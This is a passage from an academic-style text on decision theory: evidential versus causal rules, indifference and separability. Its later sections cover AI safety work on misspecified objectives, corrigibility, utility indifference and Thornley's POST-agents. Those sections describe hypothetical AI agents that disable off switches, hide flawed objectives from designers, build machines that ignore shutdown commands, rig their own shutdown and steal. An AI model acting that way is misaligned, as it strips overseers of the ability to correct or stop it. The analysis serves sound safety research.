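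The causal theorist's main reason is that the courier can't do anything about the migraine. Joyce (2016), in *Causal decision theory*, gives the same argument for talking in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin. Suppose the owner of the building offers the courier something worth 5 to leave the hall dark. If she accepts, she will be 5 better off whether or not she has a migraine. But if the offer doesn't affect the correlation, the dark hall and the payment together have a desirability of −3, which is less than −2, so she should refuse under the evidential rule.

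An evidential theorist can reply that couriers who refuse have better evenings on average than those who accept (−2 against −3), and that the courier should want to be one of those who refuse. The causal theorist will answer that refusers do better because fewer of them were going to get a migraine, not because they refused. This seems right as advice about what to do, since nobody who accepts the money would have been better off refusing it.

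There are also theoretical reasons to prefer the evidential rule. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, whereas causal theories need beliefs about what would happen if the agent did something. According to Joyce, Jeffrey accepted that an agent's causal beliefs matter but hoped to explain them in terms of conditional probabilities. Joyce thinks this cannot work unless the propositions involved already have causal content. The evidential rule also had the better mathematical foundation until *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* gave both sides the same one.

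Evidential theorists can also question the example. If the courier noticed that the light was irritating her, she would already have evidence that a migraine was likely, and leaving the hall dark would add little to it. Her probability of a migraine would then be about the same whether she left the light on or off, and she would be nearly indifferent under both rules. This reply shows that the conflict is rarer than the example suggests, but it does not cover a courier who is unaware of her own symptoms.

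If the two sides share a theory of value, as Joyce maintains, they differ only in how they suppose that the agent performs an act. An evidential theorist supposes that the hall is dark as if she had learned it, which raises the probability of a migraine to 0.8. A causal theorist asks how things would be if the courier left it dark, and leaves the probability unchanged. Neither kind of supposition changes the agent's basic desires. In Joyce's words, "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* similarly treats the evidential and causal rules as two rules of choice within Jeffrey and Bolker's framework. On this view the courier has one set of values, and whether she counts as indifferent to the light depends on the kind of supposition.

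The philosopher Brad Armendt proposed a way to detect the influence of evidence from preferences alone. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* describes the method as comparing the value of an act with its value on the hypothesis that the agent performs it. For the courier, leaving the hall dark is worth −5, but on the hypothesis that she leaves it dark, it is worth −8. The gap shows that the hypothesis is evidence about something else she cares about. The gap disappears once the migraine is settled. Given a migraine, a dark hall is worth −10 with or without the hypothesis. Armendt uses this condition to pick out the states that a causal theorist should use. The chapter presents the idea as suggestive but expresses doubt that a pattern of indifference can by itself show what causes what.

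In causal decision theory, indifference within each column of a decision table does not settle every choice. *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* (Charlow 2020) discusses a smoker who prefers to smoke given that he will get cancer, and also given that he will not. Suppose his values are these:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Do not smoke | −92 | 8 |

Smoking is better by 2 in both columns. But if smoking raises his probability of cancer from 0.02 to 0.2, it is worth 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −10, while not smoking is worth 0.02 × (−92) + 0.98 × 8 = 6. Removing the small pleasure of smoking would make the rows identical, but it would not make him indifferent. Because smoking causes cancer, both theories tell him not to smoke. Charlow argues that the table is a malformed representation of the question. Gibbard's causal version of Savage's theory excludes such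 tables because it requires the agent to be certain that each state is independent of what she does. The smoker therefore can't use "cancer" and "no cancer" as his columns in the way the courier can use "migraine" and "no migraine".

Even where the act has no influence on the state, a causal tie can be unstable. In an example from Skyrms, a demon has predicted which of two acts a woman will choose, and she is certain that the prediction is right. If the demon predicted the first act and she performs it, she gets 1. If the demon predicted the second and she performs it, she gets 2. If the prediction is wrong, she gets nothing. Let p be her probability that she will perform the first act, and therefore also that the demon predicted it. The causal values are

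U(first act) = p × 1

U(second act) = (1 − p) × 2

When p is 2/3, both acts are worth 2/3 and the woman is indifferent. But as soon as she leans towards the first act, it becomes better. When p is 0.9, the first act is worth 0.9 and the other only 0.2. As the courier with migraines makes up her mind to leave the hall dark, the probability of a migraine rises to 0.8, but the causal value of both acts falls to −8. She remains indifferent because the light makes no difference in either column, whereas any new belief about her own choice could end the woman's indifference.

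### Describing the outcomes more fully

Savage knew that nobody can describe an outcome completely, and he distinguished the simplified "small world" of an actual decision from the "grand world" behind it. Allwein, Yang and Harrison (2011), in *Qualitative Decision Theory via Channel Theory*, quote Joyce's definition, which makes the distinction precise. An agent faces a grand-world problem if there is no outcome O and no proposition X such that she strictly prefers "O and X" to "O and not-X", so adding detail to an outcome never makes it better or worse for her. For the courier with the bench in her hall, "the parcel is on time and the light is on" is not such an outcome, because she prefers it when nobody is asleep.

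Joyce objects that Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only in a grand world. It can go wrong, for example, when the light has an automatic switch. Suppose travellers shelter in the hall when it rains, so that the probability of a sleeper is 0.9 on a wet night and 0.1 on a dry one. If wet and dry nights are equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5, as before. The courier can set the switch to turn the light on only when it is wet, or only when it is dry.

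If she describes the outcomes as "lit" and "dark", each is worth 0 to her, and Savage's formula values both settings at 0. But the weather changes what a lit hall is worth:

des(lit and wet) = 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 4 = −3.2

des(dark and dry) = 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.2

The "on when wet" setting yields one or the other, so it is worth −3.2. By the same calculation, "on when dry" is worth 3.2. A lit hall is worth 0 on average across wet and dry weather, but that average does not apply to a switch that lights the hall in only one of them. Savage's formula goes wrong because it assumes state-independence, which means it uses the same value for "lit" in both kinds of weather.

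Savage's own remedy is to add detail until no such dependence remains. Joyce thinks that this does not help with the decisions people actually face, because their outcomes always leave something out. He recommends Jeffrey's formula, which works for any division of the possibilities. If exactly one of the propositions E1, E2 and so on must be true, then

des(X) = P(E1 given X) × des(X and E1) + P(E2 given X) × des(X and E2) + …

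The courier can divide the possibilities by weather, by whether someone is asleep, or by both, and "on when wet" always comes out at −3.2. Joyce calls this property partition invariance. Causal decision theory, as usually stated, lacks it, and Joyce restores it by applying Jeffrey's formula to the agent's beliefs under the causal supposition of each act. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) accepts Joyce's complaint about small worlds but responds instead by using causal models to say what depends on the agent's act. It also aims to preserve the causal theorist's conviction that a correlation between the act and something the act cannot cause should be irrelevant to choice.

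Under partition invariance, mentioning the bench cannot change an agent's values for the coarse outcomes if those values are already the right averages. She can now see that the 0 is an average of −4 and 4, but it stays 0 until she learns something about the bench. So if she was indifferent between a lit and a dark hall, and stops being indifferent when somebody mentions sleeping travellers, either the remark changed her probabilities or her original values were not averages over those cases, perhaps because she had never thought of them.

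People often have to work out what they think of a new detail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* models this as a refinement of the agent's values in Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, and shows that such refinement can sometimes remove an apparent dilemma between values the agent could not compare. A courier who cannot weigh safety against waste may be able to once she asks who uses the hall and how much power the bulb takes. She would then have a preference where she had none before, although nothing about the hall has changed.

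This assumes that there is a right average for the coarse value to match. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) doubts that a decision comes with a ready-made framework of this kind. He thinks people construct small worlds in order to judge probability and value. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. If Shafer is right, a tie may result from the framework the agent used to compare the options. A courier who left the bench out of her decision table did not necessarily misjudge a value she already had.

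### When indifference does carry over

Let c be a complete account of how everything the courier cares about, other than the light, turns out. Suppose that the light and the rest contribute to value separately, so that for every c

des(L and c) = v(L) + w(c)

des(not-L and c) = v(not-L) + w(c)

Here v is the subvalue of the light's being on or off, and w(c) is the value of everything else. This is additive separability. Taking the average over c gives

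des(L) − des(not-L) = v(L) − v(not-L) + (average of w given L − average of w given not-L)

The first difference is the light's own contribution, and the bracketed term is what the light indicates about the rest. Carrying indifference from one context to another requires different assumptions about the two parts.

Under additive separability, a tie in one complete context is a tie in all of them. If the courier is indifferent between a lit and a dark hall on a night when the parcel is late and nobody is around, then v(L) = v(not-L), and she is indifferent between them on every other kind of night. The sleeper case violates additive separability, because switching the light on adds 8 when the bench is empty and subtracts 8 when it is occupied. The migraine case satisfies it, with v(L) = v(not-L), but the courier still prefers to hear that the hall is lit. The bracket is 6, because a migraine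 subtracts 10 and its probability is 0.6 lower given a lit hall.

The bracket is zero if the light is probabilistically independent of everything else she cares about. The weights are then the same with the light on and off, so indifference in every complete context guarantees indifference overall. In the migraine case, if B is equally probable with the hall lit or dark, both are worth −10 × P(B). But even with independence, overall indifference doesn't guarantee indifference in each context. The light was already independent of the sleeper, and the courier was indifferent overall despite having a strong preference in each case.

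An overall tie remains a tie as long as the agent's basic desires and all her probabilities stay the same. The courier with the bench will stay indifferent to the light as long as she gives S probability 1/2. But she may not be indifferent given S, because considering the light given S means treating S as certain. In the migraine case, the same conditions preserve a preference instead of a tie.

If additivity and independence both hold, des(L) − des(not-L) equals v(L) − v(not-L), so she is indifferent overall if and only if she is indifferent in every complete context. She can also learn that the parcel is late, or that her brother is ill, and remain indifferent to the light, provided that the news does not make the light a sign of anything else she cares about.

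Some news leaves her values separable but destroys the independence between the parcel and the light. Suppose a punctual parcel is worth 6 to her and a late one 0, and she learns that either the parcel is punctual and the light is on, or it is late and the light is off. A lit hall is now worth 6 and a dark one 0, although she has no interest in lighting. The disjunctions that ruled out ethical neutrality work in the same way.

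The argument doesn't require full additivity, only that the direction of her preference never changes. If she prefers the light on in one complete context, she must prefer it on in all of them. Given independence, the differences then can't cancel out, so she can be indifferent overall only if she is indifferent in every context she thinks possible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls preferences "weakly separable" if the ranking of two lists of attributes that differ in one place never depends on what is in the other places. In an earlier chapter's example of someone who wants to be free from pain and to be admired, this would mean that her preference for being free from pain doesn't depend on whether she is admired.

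| | In pain | Free from pain |
|---|---|---|
| Admired | 1 | 5 |
| Not admired | −5 | 0 |

Being admired is worth 6 more to this person than not being admired when they are in pain, and 5 more when they are not. The values are therefore not additive, but the person prefers being admired in both cases. The example of the sleeper's light fails even this weaker test, which requires only that the preference stay the same across contexts.

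Strong separability applies the same requirement to lists that differ in several places at once. Someone might prefer a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40 square metres when both cost £500, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400. These preferences violate strong separability, although they may satisfy weak separability. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over such lists have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable, provided that at least three attributes matter and, for some infinite sets, that a further technical condition holds. An observer can therefore test for additivity from someone's ranking of whole flats, without asking for any numbers.

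Such a test has to use whole situations, since what someone thinks of an attribute by itself can be misleading. In *Separability*, Weirich (2015) describes a diner who prefers less pepper to more when tasting pepper alone, but prefers two dashes to one on both a carrot salad and a beet salad. Weirich therefore counts a part as separable only if the agent's preferences about it are the same in every context and agree with how the agent ranks the part by itself.

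When preferences are not separable, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the observer may have listed the wrong attributes. The courier presumably has no basic desire about the bulb. She wants travellers to sleep undisturbed and people to cross the hall safely, and her preferences about the two may well be separable. This seems a better description of what she cares about, but it doesn't make her indifference to the light any more robust, because she still has to know who is in the hall to know whether lighting it serves her aims.

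Weirich's interest in separability is practical, because an agent can use it to work out what she can leave out of a decision. If her ranking of deliveries does not depend on the light, she can compare two routes by their deliveries alone whenever both leave the hall in the same condition. But in the courier's original choice, going through the hall left the light on and going by the yard left it off, so she could ignore the light only if v(L) and v(not-L) were equal, or differed too little to outweigh the difference between the deliveries.

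## Artificial agents whose objective leaves consequences out

A human courier has views about wasted electricity and sleeping travellers even if the sender never mentions them, but a robot courier has only the objective its designers gave it. If that objective covers only punctual delivery, the hall light has a weight of zero, and so does everything else the designers did not think of. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied what such agents do to the things their objectives leave out. They have also tried to use indifference as a safety measure, by designing agents that have no preference about whether people switch them off.

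### What a weight of zero does

If the light makes no difference to the delivery, the robot's way of breaking ties determines whether the light ends up on. A robot that picks at random between two equally good routes will light the hall about half the time, and one that takes the first route on its list may light it every night. The robot has no reason to bring about the result the sender dislikes, but nothing protects her from it.

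A robot has a reason to change a feature its objective omits if that feature uses up something the robot needs. Suppose a building has 10 units of electricity a day, of which x go to the robot's deliveries and y to lighting. The person who requested the robot values the result at √x + √y, but the designers gave the robot only √x as its objective.

| Deliveries (x) | Lighting (y) | Robot's objective | Requester's value |
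|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The robot takes all 10 units, which leaves the requester with 3.16 instead of the 4.47 she would get from an even split. If it starts from the top row and shifts the electricity gradually, she benefits at first and may conclude that the objective was good. Every step past the even split then leaves her worse off. The last unit adds 0.16 to the robot's objective but leaves her 0.84 worse off. The robot takes it anyway because its objective gives y no weight, so any gain in x outweighs any loss in y.

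If deliveries could never use more than 5 units of electricity, the robot would be indifferent to what happened to the rest, and the lighting would again depend on how it breaks ties. But an objective can sound limited when it isn't. A robot that maximises the probability of a punctual delivery can always use more electricity to check the gate again or keep a second robot ready, even if this only raises the probability from 0.99 to 0.991.

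### A general result about omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the robot's changes to the world settle into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

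The minimum may be tolerable. Lighting cannot fall below zero, so the requester ends up only 1.31 below her best result. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. It applies to every objective that always rewards more of its own attributes and omits others, whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

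Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total value of all four rises at first and then falls below where it started. The same happens if it optimises any other pair.

The theorem explains how an agent can ruin things it has no interest in harming, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources, that the objective always rewards more of the attributes it includes, and that the optimisation goes on indefinitely. A hall light may not compete with anything a robot needs, so the theorem does not imply that an agent will ruin everything its objective omits.

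Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered remedies. The person gains if the robot has to keep every omitted attribute at its present level, or if she can keep revising the objective. In the top row of the table, a little more electricity is worth three times as much to her when used for deliveries as when used for lighting. She can therefore let the robot pursue √x for a while and stop it at the even split, where a little more is worth the same in either use. The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If the robot might give up a lot of lighting for a tiny gain in deliveries, the only way to guarantee that she loses nothing is to switch it off immediately. She also can't revise the objective unless the robot lets her.

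### Indifferent ends and useful means

Suppose a robot assigns utility 10 to making a delivery and probability 0.2 to someone switching it off on the way. Its expected utility is 8. If it can disable the off switch by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility rises to 9, so it disables the switch. The objective gives the switch itself no weight (its subvalue, in the terms of the previous section, is zero), so the whole difference comes from the switch's effect on the delivery. An agent can be indifferent to something as an end and still have a strong reason to change it as a means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which the philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes in *The Shutdown Problem*.

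Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that an agent usually has a reason to resist a change of objective. If it pursues U and its designers replace U with something else, it will probably achieve less of U. It may therefore try to hide from them that U was a mistake. *Corrigibility* calls an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists such corrections.

### Charging an agent for its side-effects

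Designers cannot list everything an agent might affect, but they could penalise it for changing anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal of this kind by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. It compares the likely state of the world with the state the world would have been in if the agent had never existed, and penalises large differences.

Suppose the yard gate is open with a probability of only 0.4. As before, an early parcel is worth 10, a punctual one 6 and a late one 0, and a parcel that never arrives is also worth 0. The yard is then worth 4 to the robot and the hall 6. Now charge it c for each difference from a world without it. The delivered parcel counts as a difference on either route, and the lit hall counts as another. The options are worth

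hall: 6 − 2c

yard: 4 − c

staying in the depot: 0

If c is below 2, the robot still lights the hall. If c is between 2 and 4, it goes by the yard, as the designers intended. If c is above 4, it stays in the depot. The designers can find the right range only if they know roughly what the delivery is worth, and the range also depends on how they count differences. If the hall has ten bulbs and each counts as a separate difference, a much smaller penalty will keep the robot out of the hall.

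This kind of penalty also applies to effects that people want. Suppose the parcel contains invitations to a party that nobody would have attended otherwise. Every guest who comes is a difference from a world without the robot, so the penalty gives the robot a reason to deliver the invitations and then stop people from coming. The designers could exempt the guests, but they would then be listing consequences again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubt that it is easy to make an agent reliably avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

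A narrower approach penalises specific acts, such as blocking the off switch or deceiving the designers. Soares and colleagues object that the agent still benefits from the result of the forbidden act, so it has a reason to look for a way to get that result that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather build an agent that gains nothing from resisting.

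### A compensating term for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a way to make an agent indifferent to being shut down. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 2 if people shut it down. The designers add 8 to its utility for being shut down, so that both outcomes are worth 10.

Say the robot can interfere with the shutdown button, which would lower the probability of shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 but also make continued work worth only 9. Without the added term, its options are worth

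leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

interfere: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3

so it interferes. With the term, leaving the button alone is worth 10. If the robot interferes, the term becomes 7, because it makes up only the difference between 9 and 2. Interfering is therefore worth 9 whether or not a shutdown follows, and the robot leaves the button alone.

A fixed bonus would not work for long. Soares and colleagues show that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if the bonus is too low and try to bring it about if the bonus is too high. A bonus that is right today will be too low tomorrow if the agent's prospects improve. The term therefore has to depend on the agent's action, a:

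f(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses the button, given a) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does, given a)

They prove that once somebody presses the button, the term no longer depends on what the agent does, so the agent does whatever its shutdown objective rewards. They also prove that before the button is pressed, every action is worth exactly what it would be worth if nobody were going to press it. The agent will therefore not give up any expected value to make shutdown more or less likely.

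*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015) describes a shutdown signal that travels along a wire to a point where a random event either lets it through or, very rarely, blocks it. In the simplest version of the method, the designers assign the same utility to any two worlds that differ only in this event, which makes the event ethically neutral in Ramsey's original sense. The version with a compensating term guarantees only that shutdown and continued work are equally good on average, given what has happened so far, which is closer to indifference in Jeffrey's sense. In both versions the agent acts as though the signal will never get through, although it has no false beliefs about the wire.

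Armstrong also applies the method to changes in an agent's objective. When an agent switches from objective u to objective v, the designers subtract what it expects to achieve by v and add what it would have expected to achieve by keeping u. The agent therefore pursues u fully until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) extends the idea to other conditions that an agent might manipulate. In its example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to people who wear them. The robot gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband, loses 1 for serving someone without, and loses 1 for asking to see identification. Humans check 1% of customers, and the robot loses another 1 if they find that it made a mistake at the door. Two-thirds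 of the customers who look too young are too young. If the robot gives one of them a wristband, its expected penalty is less than 0.01 and its gain of 1 is nearly certain, so it gives everybody a wristband.

One solution is to make the reward for a drink depend on whether the customer would have received a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The robot's actions at the door can't change that. Serving someone who looks too young is now worth 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3, so the robot has no reason to give that person a wristband.

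### What the compensation does not secure

An agent that is indifferent to whether people shut it down has no reason to preserve their ability to do so. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent may dismantle the shutdown button's mechanism if it needs the materials. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for machines on a building site. If making the machines obey a shutdown command takes a little extra effort, the agent has no reason to make it.

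| | Normal work | Shutdown | Compensating term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the command | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10.1 | −1,000 | 1,010.1 |

The term raises the value of shutdown to that of normal work in each row, so the agent gains 0.1 by choosing the machines that ignore the command. It would make the same choice no matter how bad the shutdown was. The same reasoning applies if the agent builds successors or rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues, who include Armstrong, write that a different version of the method avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, and therefore take bad gambles. Armstrong's 2015 paper still lists the failure as a problem, which a small change to the method might solve.

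The agent may also arrange for its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if the coin lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can also build an arm that presses the shutdown button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility, given that the button is not pressed, is 10. The compensating term gives the agent the same amount if the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore has an expected utility of 10, so the agent builds it, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

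This resembles the case of the courier who leaves a light on because a lit hall suggests that she has no migraine. Soares and colleagues compare the problem with evidential decision theory and suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve it. They consider the failure to preserve the shutdown mechanism harder to fix, because the compensation itself causes it.

There is also a practical obstacle, because adding the term requires access to the agent's utility function. The designers of today's most capable systems train them by a vast automated process of trial and error and have little idea what goes on inside the result. Neither Armstrong nor Soares and colleagues explain in their papers how to train such a system to have the compensated utilities.

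### Indifference among several agents

Compensation can make an agent indifferent to its own shutdown without making it indifferent to the shutdown of other agents. The essay *Indifference* describes two self-driving cars that train for a race on a cold track. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely. They compensate it for the interruption so that it does not learn to avoid ice, because the race itself will be in the tropics.

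Suppose each car has an even chance of winning, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If one car forces the other onto the ice, the controllers brake the second car, and the first is certain to win. The second car's compensation keeps its expected reward at 0.5, so it makes no effort to avoid the ice. The first car's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1, so each car learns to push the other onto the ice.

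The essay's solution is to correct every car's reward for every interruption. In this case, the car that stays on the track loses 0.5 and the car on the ice gains 0.5, so neither ends up better off. To calculate the corrections, the designers need to know what each agent would do and what counts as optimal behavior when several agents respond to one another. A commenter objects that these are large assumptions and a new agent could join later and upset the balance.

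### Why agents usually care about shutdown

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about when an agent will try to influence a shutdown button. The theorems concern trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions that could make up the agent's life.

According to one theorem, an agent that can change the probability of the button being pressed, without affecting anything else, will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed. It will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes six conditions. The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available, its preferences are transitive, and it thinks at least one step ahead. It also prefers a better chance of what it prefers, does not mind shifts of probability between things it ranks equally,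 and does not care about the act of interfering with the button in itself.

Another theorem suggests that such preferences are hard to avoid. It assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, complete and, as before, independent of the other available options. If such an agent has no preference between two trajectories, anything better than one is also better than the other, and likewise for anything worse. Thornley applies this to an agent that always prefers to discover more facts in a life of a given length. Suppose it can discover from 0 to 5 facts in a short life and from 0 to 5 in a long one. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, the agent can be indifferent within at most 6, because each short life can tie with only one long life. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one life to the other, so it has a reason to influence the button.

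The remaining theorem concerns patience. Suppose an agent prefers discovering 5 facts now and 5 later to discovering 5 now and then shutting down. If it is patient, it may also prefer 4 now and 7 later to 5 now and 5 later. By transitivity, it then prefers 4 now and 7 later to 5 now and a shutdown. Thornley concludes that a patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will accept a greater loss. The example supports this conclusion but does not prove it, because the agent gets 2 extra facts later as well as avoiding shutdown, and it might refuse to give up anything just to keep running.

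An agent that does not try to influence the button must violate at least one condition of each theorem that would otherwise apply to it. According to Thornley, Armstrong's agents do so because their preferences depend on which options are available. The first theorem also would not apply to an agent that was averse to interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts anyone could confirm that training had made this aversion strong and general enough.

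### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes after the same number of steps, but none between trajectories of different lengths. These missing preferences are preferential gaps, which remain even if either trajectory is improved. Thornley uses "lack of preference" to mean only that the agent would choose at random between the two trajectories.

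A POST-agent that chooses at random whether to resist shutdown would be no use. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between two definite lengths. It gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, so resisting shutdown only changes those probabilities. The argument that it will not resist then depends on these premises:

- The agent has no preference between two gambles unless they give positive probability to the same lengths. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions, one of which is Negative Dominance, the axiom that conflicted with independence in the example of the apples and oranges.
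- If it has no preference between the possible results of a gamble, it will not pay to make one of them more likely. Someone who has no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel will not bribe the shopkeeper to fix the wheel.
- When it has several options, it never takes one that is worse than another, and it chooses at random among the rest.
- Resisting shutdown costs it something, such as time or energy that it could have spent on its goals.

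Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips. Each cell gives the total number of paperclips the agent will make if shutdown comes at that point, followed by the probability of shutdown then.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (0.9) | 3 (0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (0.1) | 2 (0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares only trajectories of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each of the two possible lengths, so it allows shutdown. The main attraction of the proposal is that designers can keep the agent from resisting without giving it the right preferences between trajectories of the same length, as long as it does not value resistance for its own sake.

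To be useful, the agent also has to choose when one option is better for one length of life and worse for another. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent adds up the utilities for the different lengths and ignores how likely each length is. This requires a common scale, which Thornley constructs with a version of Ramsey's comparison of differences. The agent compares two gambles, each with an even chance of a short life and a long one. One gives it an extra dollar in the short life, and the other does so in the long life. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, a dollar is worth the same to it in both lives. The length of life replaces Ramsey's coin here, although the agent is not indifferent to it in Ramsey's sense, because it cannot rank the lengths at all.

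This agent has an advantage over Armstrong's in the example of the building machines. If it gives both lengths equal weight, machines that obey the shutdown command are worth 10 + 2 = 12 to it, and machines that ignore the command are worth 10.1 − 1,000 = −989.9. So it chooses the machines that obey, whereas Armstrong's agent does not. But it would not give up anything to repair a broken shutdown button if the repair only made an early shutdown more likely.

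Thornley also has a method for training agents to satisfy POST. An agent receives less reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and it cannot remember what it chose before, so it learns to vary the length at random. Thornley and colleagues tested this on simple agents in 2025 and found that it worked well, but those tests do not establish that it works on the large systems it is meant for. Thornley cites a 2025 Palisade Research report on reasoning models that resist shutdown to support the worry about such systems.

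### Objections to the proposal

An agent that ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent makes money for its user and can either work or steal. Working brings in $1 and almost certainly lets the agent go on to earn another $100. Stealing brings in $2, but people will then almost certainly shut the agent down before it can earn the $100.

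| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 (0.01) | $101 (0.99) | $100 |
| Steal | $2 (0.99) | $102 (0.01) | $3 |

Stealing is better by $1 in each column, so the agent steals, even though this leaves the user with $3 on average instead of $100. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is a reasonable answer for mistakes that people notice and can fix, but much less reassuring if a single reckless act can do permanent damage.

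A POST-agent can also have a reason to manage the news, like the agent that built an arm to press its own button. It could build a robot in advance that resists shutdown on its behalf only if a coin lands heads and the agent's prospects are good. The robot makes a long life more likely when prospects are good, so it raises what the agent can expect given a long life. In one of Thornley's cases, that expected value rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while the expected value given a short life stays at $2. If the robot costs $1, which is subtracted from both values, they add up to $3.33 with the robot and $4.50 without it, so the agent does not build it. A cheap enough robot would still be worth building. Thornley expects such arrangements to be expensive, and expects an agent that makes one to choose the cheapest method, which will usually be easy to notice.

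Evidence can undermine the argument for allowing shutdown even without an advance commitment. Suppose the paperclip agent thinks that if it resists shutdown and survives, it must be very powerful and will therefore make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Resisting is now better in the column for late shutdown, so allowing shutdown is no longer better in every column. Thornley replies that surviving after only a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put few resources into resisting and would probably fail. This reply is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about what agents will believe, which does not follow from POST.

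A POST-agent might also block its own shutdown without trying to resist, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the best site. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut it down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. The agent might also create new agents that do resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way for it to get help is to copy itself, and that exact copies will be POST-agents too. Making a different kind of agent would probably require a training process, which people could watch for.
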